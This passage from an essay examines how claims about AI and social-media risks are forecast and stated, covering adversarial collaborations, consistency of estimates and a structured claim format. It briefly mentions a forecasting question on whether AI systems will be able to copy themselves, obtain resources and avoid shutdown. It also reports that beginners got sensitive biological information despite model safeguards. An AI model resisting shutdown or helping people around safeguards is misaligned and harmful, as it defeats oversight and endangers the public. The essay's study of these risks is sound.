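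An expert can divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. A 25% estimate of the risk could then stand for a split of 25, 75 and 0, or for one of 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6. In both cases a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe, but an expert who gives the second split admits to knowing almost nothing. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the event is. This would make advice more honest, although the splits would still be subjective and an official who hears "99.6% ignorance" would still have to decide what to do.

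A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a further problem, which matters more for policy. A forecast of extinction may already assume that governments will act. If it does, a low probability may simply reflect an expectation of good regulation, and using it to argue against regulation would be circular.

### Nearer questions

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects because people can score the results. But the questions that are easiest to settle are often the least informative. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which an AI could pass without being able to do most jobs.

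The most serious attempt to connect near-term questions with distant risks was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). In spring 2023, the organisers brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

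The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Their forecasts therefore assumed that people would respond to the risk.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Most of the disagreement was about later events, such as how well society would respond to far more capable systems. The two groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls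 in population or well-being, over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

Anyone can check whether their risk estimates are consistent. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower it to 6.2%. Then the absence of that result has to raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. People who say that a reassuring result would lower their estimate but its absence wouldn't raise it are being inconsistent.

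Forecasts on such questions are becoming much easier to get. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters had expected AI to beat their score on the forecasting benchmark by 2028. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI had probably matched skilled humans by July 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference in performance between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems.

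Legislators mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a harm is with a rule and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the legislature had decided differently.

### How to state a claim

Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated. They also compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. On extinction, 82% of the pairs really did contradict each other. On jobs only 37% did, so in most cases both speakers could have been right, perhaps about different workers or different decades. To avoid arguments of that kind, a person making a claim about risk should state:

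- the mechanism, meaning the steps from the technology to the harm
- the size of the effect, and compared with what
- the population it applies to
- the date by which it should appear
- the result that would change their mind
- their confidence in the harm and, separately, in the proposed remedy

The table applies the first five to the claim that "feeds polarise" and to a current claim about AI. The sizes are examples of what someone who believed the claim might have committed to.

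| | Feeds polarise | AI helps beginners make biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Ranking by engagement shows people posts that make them dislike the other party | Models help beginners past the mistakes that would stop them in a laboratory |
| Size | Three months with a chronological feed cuts affective polarisation by at least 0.1 standard deviations | AI at least doubles the chance of completing the core laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone |
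| Population | Adult American Facebook users | People with little laboratory experience |
| Date | By the end of 2020 | With models released by the end of 2027 |
| Result that would change the believer's mind | A confidence interval that excludes a fall of 0.1 | An interval that excludes a doubling, from a trial with about 300 people in each group |

The claim about feeds failed in this form, because the 2020 experiments ruled out a fall of more than about 0.065 standard deviations. A believer could instead make the smaller claim that a week of more hostile posts makes people somewhat colder towards the other party, which the experiment on X supports. They could also make the larger claim that ranked feeds caused at least a third of the growth in American polarisation between 2006 and 2020. No experiment has tested that claim, though the comparisons between age groups and between countries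 count against it.

A fair reader might give the smaller claim an 85% chance of being true and the larger one 15%, though another reader could defend different figures. Confidence that a law requiring chronological feeds would noticeably reduce polarisation within a few months should be lower than either, perhaps 5%. "Feeds polarise" covers all three claims, so people can use evidence for the first to argue for the last.

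The claim about biological weapons is still open, because the laboratory trial was too small to exclude a doubling. A looser version has already produced a confusing answer. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. One way to meet the standard was for a model to give "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training. The median forecast was 30%, and it happened. (One such event doesn't show that 30% was wrong, since things with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.)

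The laboratory trial, which used models from the middle of that year, found no clear benefit for beginners. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's standard didn't specify how much improvement counts or require a test with real beginners, and OpenAI judged its own models. A similar survey question, about persuasion, went unanswered because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. A claim meant to guide law should depend on a measurement that the regulated company can't redefine.

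Even a clear doubling would leave the chance of an actual attack uncertain, because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a motive. Whether a given remedy would work is a separate question. Most beginners in the computer-based study got sensitive information with little difficulty despite the models' safeguards. Someone could therefore be fairly sure that AI helps beginners but doubt that such safeguards would stop them, and expect stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders to work better.

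### Practices that help

Researchers who preregister a study publish their planned analysis in advance. The team behind the Facebook deactivation experiment did this, and it kept them from presenting the apparent shift in votes away from Trump as an established result. The evidence from medicine is broader. In 2015 the health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their main outcomes in advance. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

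Forecasters can do the same by recording their predictions. The 2025 predictions registered in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence were somewhat too high on AI's test scores and much too low on revenue, the opposite of the error AI enthusiasts are usually accused of. But registration doesn't improve a poor question, and it couldn't make Meta's short experiments measure long-term effects.

Adversarial collaboration is good at locating a disagreement. In the 2023 project, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the dispute. The method can achieve more when a disagreement can be tested now. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes how psychologists with rival theories about politics and stubbornness agreed on two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants. Opponents can also agree on policy without settling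 their forecasts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team joined Narayanan and Kapoor in supporting transparency from developers and independent audits. But collaborators can't produce evidence about events decades away, and the 2023 sceptics changed their estimate by 0.02 percentage points after spending a median of 80 hours each on the project.

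Graded confidence language gives ordinary words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Bommasani recommends the IPCC's process as a model for AI, partly because it allows reports to record dissent instead of forcing agreement. Fixed meanings are necessary because people understand such words very differently, as an exercise with 23 NATO officers showed. But they aren't sufficient, as a 2014 study in 24 countries by David Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the IPCC's intended meanings when the percentages appeared beside the words.

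With such a scale, the European Commission would have had to put a figure on its forecast that the effects of amplification "can only grow stronger", and the World Economic Forum would have had to do the same for its warning that false information "may" disrupt elections. Neither could have worked out the right figure from the scale itself, and a precise-looking term can make a guess seem like a finding.

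Publishing revisions lets others see whether a forecaster learns. Todd corrected both mistakes about growth by the end of 2025, and reports more accurate forecasts since. Critics can also find errors that the original team missed. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, the average answer would be 23%, even if none of them thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. The institute changed its wording, according to the updated discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

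That correction took only days because anyone could read the question. Critics can't check a forecast that gives only a number for the year 2100, with no reasons and no earlier test.
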